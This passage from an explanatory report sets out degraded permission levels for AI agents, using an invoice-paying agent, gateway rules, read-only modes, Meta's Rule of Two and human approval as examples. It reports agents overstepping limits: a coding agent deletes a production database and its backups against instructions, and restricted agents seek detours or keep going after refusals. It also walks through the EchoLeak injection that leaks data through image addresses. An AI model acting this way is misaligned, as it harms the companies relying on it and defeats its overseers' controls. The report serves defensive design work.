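An agent that scores 0 for safety and 100 for everything else would still average 80, which is enough for the "trusted" tier. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety and lowers the tier immediately if the agent falls below it or if the software detects an injected instruction. How often people reject the agent's proposals also limits its safety score, which cannot exceed 70 if they reject 30%.

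A score describes past actions, so it can stay high after conditions change. Suppose the invoice agent has a score of 95 with perfect accuracy when the bank changes its tool without notice, and every later payment goes to the wrong account. If accuracy is a plain average over the window, each wrong payment replaces a correct action and lowers accuracy by 2 points and the total by 0.5. After eight wrong payments the score is 91, still in the top tier. The ninth lowers it to 90.5 and takes the agent out of that tier. The separate safety minimum might react sooner, but only if the software classifies the payments as unsafe. AWS also retests an agent whenever the company changes its prompt, configuration or tool definitions, but new code behind an unchanged definition would not trigger a retest. Condition B in the invoice table would remove the bank tool before the first wrong payment, provided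 the company can detect the change.

The company can combine both approaches by making the score one more condition. For example, full service could require a score of at least 91. A poor record then lowers the service level, and so does a missing approver or an altered bank tool, however good the record is.

### How the published schemes compare

Some schemes fix an agent's level before it starts work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch and use an emergency off-switch. The essay proposes certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. If any of these changes, the developer has to apply to an outside body for renewal. This process may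 suit a planned upgrade but is far too slow for an outage in the middle of a task.

Hsu and colleagues similarly attach their tier to a particular installation and list the changes that cancel the claim. If the claim lapses, the agent becomes "unprofiled", and the company must fix the problem, suspend the work or formally accept the risk.

| Scheme | Levels | What changes the level | What it can miss |
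|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Shah | Degraded profiles set by the operator | Outages, incidents, low confidence | Whatever the operator's policy leaves out |
| Lin and colleagues | Five tiers of tools | Tool calls judged unsafe or traced to an attack | Outages and absent staff |
| Wu and colleagues | The same five tiers | Attack evidence, including from earlier tasks | Outages and absent staff |
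| AWS | Four tiers, from read and list to full access | Score over 50 actions, safety minimum, detected injection | Changes that have not yet affected results |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Five user roles | A new certificate | Failures during a task |
| Hsu and colleagues | Five tiers, defined partly by who takes over | Listed changes, expiry, new evidence | A ready-made lower level to enter |

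### Why permissions do not form one scale

Unlike a robot arm's speeds, agent permissions have no natural order. If a robot arm is safe at one speed in a given situation, it is normally safe at a slower speed too. But two agents can each have permissions the other lacks. An agent that can read passwords and reach the internet can leak them, but it may be unable to change any file. Another agent can write to a temporary file but has no access to secrets or the network.

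*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) describes a tool call by four properties: what it can read, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects it has. One call falls within the limits of another only if it does so on all four properties. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of calls cannot be ranked. The paper also shows why a tool's risk is hard to judge from its name. A user who permits a file search to find prices in a sales folder may also have permitted a search of the entire home directory.

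An agent's ability to read data and its ability to write data create different risks. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) says that reading mainly creates a risk that data leaves the company, while writing lets an attacker leave something behind or impersonate someone. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks. Blocking the tool that changes configurations stopped attacks on access rules, but attacks that sought sensitive information still succeeded every time. The result for sensitive information rests on few cases, since the undefended agent made 12 unsafe reads compared with 186 unsafe changes.

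Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) lists ten forbidden combinations, including reading files and sending data over the network. The underlying problem, according to *Scan Before You Install* (2026), is that permission to read data does not limit where the program sends it afterwards. The combination may also be spread over several agents. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it, although none could complete the transaction alone.

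A company can break up a forbidden combination by removing either part. If it fears the invoice agent will leak data, it can block the agent's access to confidential files or to the network. Neither option is a lower service level than the other, and the better one depends on which work the company wants the agent to keep doing.

Such choices are easy to miss in any numbered scale. Under the five tiers of Lin and colleagues, if a company classes its bank tool as "network", its agent loses the ability to delete a temporary file before it loses the ability to pay. The invoice table has a milder version of this problem. When only the screening service is down, the agent also can't delegate to the outside agent, although nothing is wrong with the outside agent. The company could make "no delegation" and "confirm every payment" independent restrictions, which would allow four combinations instead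 of three. But with ten independent restrictions, it would have to justify 1,024 combinations. A short scale prevents some useful work, but it leaves experts fewer levels to examine.

### Other differences from robots

ConSerts assume that guarantees never depend on each other in a circle, but agents can call one another in both directions. Suppose the outside agent confirms a supplier's account number only if the invoice agent reports that earlier payments arrived, and the invoice agent relies on that confirmation to make its report. If a and b stand for the two guarantees, then

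a = b and b = a

The equations hold whether both guarantees are true or both are false. A monitor that starts by assuming they are true would keep them in force without any evidence. A cautious monitor starts with every guarantee false and changes one to true only when evidence supports it, so here both stay false. For certificates without NOT, this method always reaches a definite result. However, the company can use it only if it knows what the outside agent depends on, and it usually doesn't.

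The evidence is also weaker than ConSerts are designed for. For example, a program that searches invoices for hidden instructions catches only some of them. Wu and colleagues calculate that a defence that works 95% of the time on a single task is more likely than not to fail at least once in fourteen tasks, if failures are independent. In tests on 50 real agent sessions, the software of Li and colleagues missed 13 of the 291 calls that went beyond the user's permission. Robots have this problem too. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the monitor detected a person nearby in only 24.8% of cases at the settings tested. A robot's builder can often choose a better sensor, but there is no sensor that can detect the intention behind a piece of text.

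Much of the remaining evidence comes from the company, which has an interest in what it shows. Hsu and colleagues therefore label each claim by its source, using three assurance levels. At the lowest level, the company compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests. At the middle level, the company tests the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor does. Even the lowest level can expose a contradiction, such as a policy that specifies read-only access when the agent's credentials allow writing.

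Some facts are easier to establish, such as whether a tool's description has changed. Lin and colleagues' harness computes a cryptographic signature for each tool's description and blocks the tool if the signature no longer matches. This would detect a change to the bank tool's description but not to its code. The bank could publish a signed version number, but the company would still have to trust the bank to update it when the code changes.

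Finally, a language model may look for another way to complete its task when it is restricted, whereas a robot arm at reduced speed does not look for another way to move the box. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examines whether agents keep to their security conditions when a protective step fails and they make a new plan. An instruction in the prompt does not reliably restrict an agent. Li and colleagues describe a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although its instructions prohibited destructive operations.

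Blocking one tool may not be enough either. Without the bank tool, the invoice agent might still use the bank's website or ask another agent to pay, and *Runtime Control for AI Agents* lists payments through an uncontrolled channel as a failure mode. The company should therefore define level 4 by its effect, that no money leaves the company's accounts, and block every route by which the agent could cause a payment.

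## Read-only and reduced-tool levels

At level 4, the invoice agent can read invoices and draft payments but not make them. To move the agent to this level, the company has to remove the bank tool while the agent is working. The company also has to check the remaining tools, because an agent that can only read may still disclose what it reads.

### Taking a tool away from a running agent

Suppose the company finds out at two in the afternoon that the bank has changed its tool. The removal then takes three steps:

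1. The gateway starts to block payment calls.
2. The gateway drops the payment tool from the list that it gives the agent.
3. The company revokes the agent's bank credentials, so that the agent cannot reach the bank by another route.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that can carry out the first two steps. It checks each tool call against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. A permit rule allows a call and a forbid rule blocks it. Both can depend on the caller, the tool and the inputs. For a call x,

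allowed(x) = (some permit rule matches x) ∧ ¬(some forbid rule matches x)

The gateway blocks any call that no rule covers, and a single forbid rule overrides all permit rules, regardless of order. Adding a forbid rule can only remove actions, as degraded levels require. When an agent drops to the lowest tier in AWS's scheme, the software restores a forbid rule against tools that write, execute or delete. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a rule that disables a single tool and an unconditional emergency rule that blocks every call.

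If a forbid rule names only the payment tool and the bank later adds a second one, a broad permit rule might let the new tool through. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action, and advises companies to block new actions until someone has reviewed them. For level 4, permitting a short list of reading tools is safer than forbidding a list of dangerous ones, because the gateway then blocks anything new by default.

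People who write rules with exceptions can loosen a rule by mistake. In an example from AWS, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order contains a limited-edition product. A developer then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now goes through. AWS offers a program that compares two sets of rules mathematically and reports, for each action, whether the new set is more permissive. The company could use it to check that its rules for level 4 allow nothing that its rules for level 3 block.

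The rules also have to be switched on. AWS provides a log-only mode for testing, which records each decision without enforcing it. If the company forgot to turn that mode off, its logs would show payments as denied while the agent continued to make them.

Removing a tool from the agent's list makes the agent less likely to try it. But an agent that loses a tool halfway through a task can still try to call it, because it has already seen the tool's name and description and may be using an old copy of the list. AWS's gateway therefore checks every call, whether or not the tool appears in the list. The gateway omits only tools that the rules would always deny, so a payment tool stays in the list if the rules allow payments below a certain amount.

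The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can run programs on a machine that holds a bank credential, it could contact the bank directly, so the company has to remove the credential too. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work only for one task and one service. For the mailbox and the accounting system, the company can replace the agent's credentials with read-only ones.

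Stopping an agent does not revoke its credentials. According to OpenAI, a token that another service has already received may still work after the company ends the task, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. If bank tokens last 15 minutes and the company stops issuing new ones at 2:00 but leaves existing ones active, a payment could still go through until 2:15. The company also has to cancel the existing tokens and find out whether the bank checks for cancellation.

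### Why an instruction does not create a level

The company could instead add "do not make any payments" to the agent's prompt, but the payment tool would still work, and the model could call it after misreading its instructions or reading an invoice that contradicts them. AWS argues that the model cannot be responsible for enforcing its own limits because its plan is the part of the system nobody can trust. Anthropic likewise says in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that instructions influence what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows.

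In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the developer Armin Ronacher examined a mode in which the agent is supposed to study a project and propose changes without making them. He had expected the tools to become read-only, but the tools for editing files remained available. As far as he could tell, only a short set of instructions and recurring reminders enforced the mode.

The current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a stronger arrangement, in which Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Users would see much the same label in either arrangement, so the label is poor evidence of a restriction. A company can test for a restriction by sending a forbidden call directly to the gateway, without involving the model, and seeing whether the gateway refuses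 it.

### How an agent that only reads can disclose data

When software fetches a web page, it sends the page's address to a server, and the address can contain almost any text. If the invoice agent fetches a page whose address ends in a supplier's account number, whoever runs the server receives that number, even though the agent has changed no file and sent no email.

An agent that can only open web addresses from a fixed list can still leak small amounts of information through which ones it chooses. Suppose an outsider runs 1,024 pages and can see which one the agent requests. Each request conveys up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so two requests are enough to reveal it. Some requests also change something on the receiving site, such as opening a link that confirms an order.

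*EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs how an attacker could have exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that retrieves a user's emails and files to answer questions. The attacker would send the user an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email, the instructions could lead it to put private data into the address of an image. The user's software would load the image automatically, sending the data out without a click. The attack got past a filter for injected instructions and a feature that removed suspicious links. It also got past a list of approved addresses, because a Microsoft service on that list made the outside request on Copilot's behalf.

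Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, reports that the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft had fixed it by June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to act. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reported another flaw in the same assistant, which Microsoft has also fixed. Clicking a prepared link could make Copilot search the user's data and include it in outgoing requests. Each fix closed one route for leaking data, but an assistant that combines private data, text from strangers and outgoing requests can have others.

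### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this danger into a condition on combinations of capabilities. It applies until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injected instructions. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

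If a, b and c are 1 when the agent has the property and 0 when it does not, the rule is

a + b + c ≤ 2

An agent that needs all three properties must not run autonomously and requires at least a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta credits Willison's similar "lethal trifecta" as one inspiration. Property C is broader than the trifecta's third element, a way to send data out, because it also covers changes such as payments.

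Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant. An attacker sends it spam with instructions to collect private messages and forward them. The developer can give up A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or B by running it without access to real private data. To give up C, the developer can let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

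An agent can make only some configuration changes during a session. Text remains in the model's context after the agent has read it, so A and B in effect stay true until a new session begins, but C can be switched off earlier. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet with A and C, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It can't regain that ability in the same session, because the session would then have all three properties.

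Levels 3 and 4 of the invoice agent match the rule. Incoming invoices give the agent property A, and the company's financial records give it property B. At level 3 the agent can also make payments, which gives it property C, so an approver supervises each payment. Level 4 removes property C. Full service fits the rule only if payments run in a separate session, which receives the checked amount and account number but none of the invoice's own text. The session that reads invoices may then contact only services the company trusts.

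Meta does not present the rule as sufficient. The rule does not cover ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, an agent that makes payments based on the company's own purchase orders satisfies the rule because it lacks property A, but it can still misread an amount. A design can also satisfy the rule on paper but fail because a person confirms a warning without reading it.

### A working definition of read-only

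A useful definition of "read-only" has to cover disclosure as well as changes. A level is read-only if the agent changes no state, sends information only to named destinations, and can read only what its task requires. The last condition limits what a leak can contain, though it does not prevent one.

| Requirement | Invoice agent at level 4 | What the company might overlook |
|---|---|---|
| No state change | No payment route; mailbox access is read-only | Saving a draft is itself a change |
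| Named destinations only | The provider of the language model | Images in a draft may load when someone opens it |
| No access beyond the task | Open invoices, their purchase orders and supplier records | A shared mailbox may contain payroll data |

Level 4 is not strictly read-only, because the agent saves drafts. The company can limit this exception by storing the drafts where no program acts on them and displaying them as plain text, without images or live links. OpenAI's *Permissions*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, similarly warns that an agent may write a script in a folder where it has permission, and that another tool or person may later run the script outside the agent's restrictions.

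The company should list a destination only if it knows who can read the data sent there and whether the service forwards requests. The language model's provider is also a destination, though an easy one to forget, because it may receive the prompts, documents and tool results the agent uses. If the company wants to screen payees overnight, it can add the screening service to the list. The gateway should then let the agent send only the payee's name, since a free-text field could carry anything the agent has read.

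Drafts can still be wrong under these restrictions. Instructions injected into an invoice can lead the agent to put an attacker's account number in a draft, so someone has to check the number against the company's records before releasing the payment.

### Checking a tool's own label

Software often uses a label on each tool to decide whether it belongs in a read-only level. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program for running agents. Its read-only mode denies every tool that lacks a read-only flag. A tool wrongly flagged as read-only passes this check, although later rules may still stop it. Jin and colleagues do not assume that descriptions from outside servers are trustworthy, so someone on the company's side has to verify the flag.

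According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for an outside tool whose own labels include "destructive", even if they also include "read-only". Trusting a false "read-only" label could let a payment through, which is worse than the unnecessary approval request caused by a false "destructive" label. The company can enforce a read-only label by giving the tool a credential that doesn't permit changes. The service behind the tool will then refuse any change the tool attempts, even if the label is wrong.

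### Read-only and restricted modes in shipped products

Products use these terms for quite different restrictions. Claude Code, Codex and Continue are coding agents. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes that agent's planning mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a restricted mode for a general assistant.

| Mode | What it restricts | What it still permits |
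|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, plan mode | Edits, until the user approves a plan | Reading files; running commands to explore |
| Codex, read-only profile | Changes by commands on the user's machine | Connectors and outside tools, under separate controls |
| Continue, plan mode | File changes and terminal commands | Fetching web pages; all tools connected through the Model Context Protocol |
| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | Live web requests and several tools | Cached web pages, uploaded files and enabled apps |

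Continue's mode does not meet the definition, although its documentation calls the available operations read-only. An agent in this mode can read private project files and fetch web pages, which may give it all three of Meta's properties. It can also use any connected outside tool, and some of those tools may write data.

In Claude Code's plan mode, a second model may review exploratory commands in place of the user. In sessions with bypass available, neither normally reviews them. Anthropic says that from version 2.1.212 to 2.1.217, sessions without bypass instead asked the user about every command outside a built-in read-only set, even where the second model was available. Because the details change between releases, a company that relies on plan mode has to know which version its staff are running. Rules that explicitly deny a tool are more reliable, because Claude Code applies them in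 every mode, including bypass.

Lockdown Mode limits how data can leave ChatGPT. ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI says that injected instructions can still appear in a cached page or an uploaded file and affect the answer. The mode also does not guarantee that it will prevent every data leak. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, OpenAI lists enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of capabilities as remaining risks.

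Codex lets a company build a level closer to the definition. A profile can make files read-only, hide those that contain passwords and limit network access to named domains. On a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the profile. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company's own Codex setup allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. However, these profiles cover only commands on the user's machine, so a read-only profile would not stop the invoice agent's payment if the agent reached its bank through a separate connector.

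## Human confirmation as a degraded level

When the screening service fails or unchecked text could influence a payment, the invoice agent drops to level 3, where a person has to confirm each payment. Confirmation protects the company only if the approver catches the errors that the failed condition would have prevented. Whether they do depends on what they see, how much time they have and how closely they look.

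### From request to payment

When the agent requests a payment at level 3, the gateway holds the call. It shows the payment to the approver, waits for an answer, and then either makes the call or returns a refusal to the agent.

People soon tire of confirming every action an agent takes. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests considering whether an action can be reversed when deciding whether to ask for confirmation. By that test, the invoice agent can save a draft without asking, but it needs confirmation for a bank transfer because the company may never get the money back.

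The approver needs to see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' use of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. For a payment, the prompt should show the amount, the purchase order, whether the account number matches the supplier's record, and that nobody has screened the payee.

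*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that some of the information an approver needs lies outside the action. A payment of €4,000 looks ordinary until the approver learns that two other payments went to the same new account that morning. The gateway should take such facts from the company's own records rather than from the agent, because an agent misled by an invoice could explain the payment convincingly.

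The approver needs the authority to approve a payment of that amount, and the gateway has to verify who is answering. If approvals arrive by email and the agent can send from the approver's mailbox, it could approve its own payments. The company should also state that the approver must be a person, because another agent could otherwise fill that role.

Silence has to count as refusal. If nobody answers within, say, four hours, the request expires and the payment returns to the drafts.

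Finally, the approval has to apply to one exact action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the software executes. To prevent this, the gateway can compute a cryptographic fingerprint h of the complete request, including the account number, amount, invoice number and tool version. It stores the fingerprint with the approval and checks it again before paying. For an approved request x and a payment call y,

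pay(y) = (h(y) = h(x)) ∧ approval unused ∧ approval not expired ∧ g₃

The condition g₃ means that the agent still qualifies for level 3. Each approval works only once, so the agent cannot use it to pay an invoice twice. If the action runs a script, the fingerprint must cover the script's contents, or the agent could edit the script after the approval.

A refusal also needs a defined scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an interviewee who refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with another approach and did not know whether it still respected the limit. The gateway should therefore record a refusal against the invoice and the payee, and block every later attempt to pay until a person reopens the case.

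### Deciding which cases need a person

The company could reduce the approver's work by adding a level that pauses only doubtful payments, but it would then need a rule for deciding which payments are doubtful. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proposes a gate for agents that act on structured answers from tools, such as a risk score labelled with the service that produced it. Software can mislabel a score or deliver an old one, so the gate allows an action only if it stays safe for every plausible reading of the answer.

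Write s for the label, x for the score, N(s) for the labels that could be the true one, and ε for the largest plausible drift in the score. For an action a,

Allow(s, x, a) = 1 only if Safe(s′, x′, a) = 1 for every s′ in N(s) and every x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε

In Delattre and colleagues' example, a record labelled "credit check" contains a risk score of 0.46, and the agent proposes to approve a transaction. The policy allows scores up to 0.60 from a credit check but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen. The label may be out of date, and the score may have drifted by up to 0.10.

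| Plausible source | Highest plausible score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit check | 0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56 | 0.60 | passes |
| Sanctions screen | 0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56 | 0.52 | fails |

The gate sends the case to a person. A program that checked the two kinds of error separately would have approved it, because only their combination is unsafe. The 0.56 is within the limit for a credit check, and the unchanged 0.46 is within the limit for a sanctions screen. With these limits, every score above 0.42 goes to review.

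Delattre and colleagues prove that no gate can avoid such reviews and keep the same guarantee. Let m be the distance from the recorded score to the nearest unsafe value under any plausible label. Here m = 0.52 − 0.46 = 0.06. If m is less than ε, at least one plausible reading is unsafe, so a gate that allows the action has broken its guarantee. Therefore

Allow = 1 implies m ≥ ε, and the share of actions allowed ≤ Pr(m ≥ ε)

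A more capable model in the gate doesn't change this limit. A fresher score can, because it reduces ε.

People may have to review many decisions. The exact version of CAGE, which requires a policy written as executable rules, left 57% of decisions autonomous on card transactions and 46% on telemetry data. Stricter versions, which learn the policy from examples, left only 2% to 14% autonomous. The card transactions were real, but the researchers wrote the policy, so the autonomous share could be quite different at another company.

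The guarantee covers one decision at a time and holds only while errors stay within the assumed limits. In the card data, the drift exceeded 0.10 once a record was about 10 seconds old. As the researchers accepted older records, the share of unsafe actions that the whole system allowed rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. They did not measure how often deployed agents receive mislabelled answers.

For the invoice agent, CAGE would help if the screening service returned a result but the company was unsure which list it came from. During an outage there is no result to test, so every payment goes to the approver.

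### When the approver runs out of time

Suppose the company makes 240 payments a day, each of which takes three minutes to check properly. If the screening service goes down, the approver needs 12 hours to check them all but has only 7. To finish on time, the approver has to cut each check to one minute and 45 seconds.

Suppose also that 0.5% of the payments are wrong, which is 1.2 a day. A careful review catches 60% of them and a hurried one 20%. All these figures are invented, and they give the following results:

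| Approach | Payments decided per day | Wrong payments that pass per day |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 240 | 1.2 |
| Careful review of all payments, 12 hours | 240 | about 0.5 |
| Hurried review of all payments, 7 hours | 240 | about 1 |
| Careful review until time runs out, 7 hours | 140 | about 0.3 |

Hurried review takes a full working day each day and stops about one wrong payment every four days. Careful review within the available hours lets fewer errors through but leaves 100 payments undecided each day. After five days the backlog is 500 payments, or 25 hours of review.

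The company can enforce the careful version by writing capacity into condition H. If n is the number of payments sent for confirmation in a day, t the time each one needs and T the approver's available time, H requires

n × t ≤ T

After 140 payments the condition fails, and the agent drops to level 4, where it drafts the remaining payments. A second approver would raise T. A selective gate would lower n, though perhaps not by enough. If the company's payments resembled the card transactions in CAGE's test, the exact version would send about 103 a day to the approver, or 5.2 hours of work. The learned versions would send at least 206, which would take more than 10 hours.

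*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument about coding agents. It concludes that a guard that refers 500 actions a day to a reviewer gives a worse outcome than one that refers five, because every referral uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The paper tests this with models of reviewers and real scored data, not with people.

### The San Francisco power cut

When one failure affects many cases at once, the confirmation requests arrive together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, gives its account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request remote confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog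 delayed responses and added to the congestion.

By Waymo's account, a surge of requests for human confirmation delayed its cars. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars had coped early in the blackout, before requests increased in the evening. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars were stuck for two minutes or more, and that cars idled while they waited for responses. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. At the time of the March 2026 hearing, the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

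The summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the local transport authority, gives the same explanation, as does Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), which covers an earlier session with the state regulator. Both repeat Waymo's explanation, and none of these accounts gives the length of the queue. The dark signals also caused gridlock, so it is unknown how much of the delay the queue caused.

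Waiting for an answer was also more dangerous here than it is for the invoice agent, because a waiting car blocks the street, while a payment awaiting confirmation can stay in the drafts. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the same director explains that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, which replaces hundreds of separate requests for a person's confirmation at dark signals. The invoice company could similarly decide in advance which suppliers it may pay during an outage, but it would have to show that those payments are safe without a person's check.

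### How closely people check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they look more closely at a rare question about the whole task than at a frequent one about a single command.

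Measuring detection requires inserting requests known to be harmful. Anthropic had a research vendor do this in coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing the case for its own product. Still, low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were the same throughout.

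People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who confirmed actions themselves approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%). Those who used an automatic mode approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions that reached them, and those who had written their own permission rules approved 66.8%. But those rules had already determined which actions the participants saw, so the comparison cannot show that writing rules makes people less careful.

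Detection rates were 13.6% and about 60% in the two experiments, which used different tasks and harmful actions. The invented rates of 20% and 60% in the payment example are close to these results. A company can measure its own rate by inserting a few false invoices and counting how many the approver stops, provided that the gateway never pays them.

Routine also affects experienced reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The typical size of the changes stayed the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. This suggests habituation, though the study doesn't show that more faulty code got through. Reviewers may also have learned which agent changes they could trust.

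Approvals given out of habit can mislead other parts of the system. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against programs that treat past approvals as a sign of trust when they adjust future permissions. In AWS's scoring scheme, frequent rejections limit an agent's safety score. If a tired approver stops reading the requests and approves them out of habit, that limit no longer applies, and the agent could earn wider permissions.

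Deliberate deception is harder still to detect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research that found people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them. This matters at level 3, which the invoice agent may have entered because of suspicious text in an invoice.

### Automatic review that returns to manual prompts

Some users respond to constant prompts by switching them off. Anthropic offers an alternative called auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions in the user's place. In August 2026 the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

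File reads and edits inside the project folder skip this review. For other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to argue for a dangerous action. It also removes tool outputs because they may contain injected instructions.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It did less well in an earlier test on real cases, where the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated the approval of an earlier, similar action as permission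 for the new one. A gateway that ties each approval to a fingerprint can't apply an earlier approval to a new action.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

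If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without an interface where a user can respond, Claude Code ends the run instead. These thresholds limit how often an agent can retry after a block. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach twenty blocks.

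The return to manual prompts is itself a degraded level, and Anthropic's experiment casts doubt on whether it protects users well. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and the reviewing model catches 89%, replacing the model with a person could reduce protection when the agent is behaving suspiciously. A user who has just seen a series of blocks may pay more attention than someone answering a routine prompt, but the experiment didn't test that situation. The company could keep the automatic review running and also require the person's approval, so that the degraded level never permits an action that would be blocked in normal operation.

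Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require providers to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026). The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

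Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to confirm each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, but the article sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of cases per person.

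The article requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The approver with 240 payments illustrates the objection, since knowing about automation bias doesn't give the approver five more hours to review them.

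The duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to these dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers probably falls outside both annexes, so the company would have to set its own standard for the approver's workload.

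## Refusing to delegate or to accept delegated work

At full service, the invoice agent asks an outside agent to look up suppliers' details, and the company's purchasing agent may ask the invoice agent to pay a deposit on an order. When a safety condition fails, the invoice agent may have to stop delegating work, refuse work delegated to it, or both.

### When the invoice agent stops delegating

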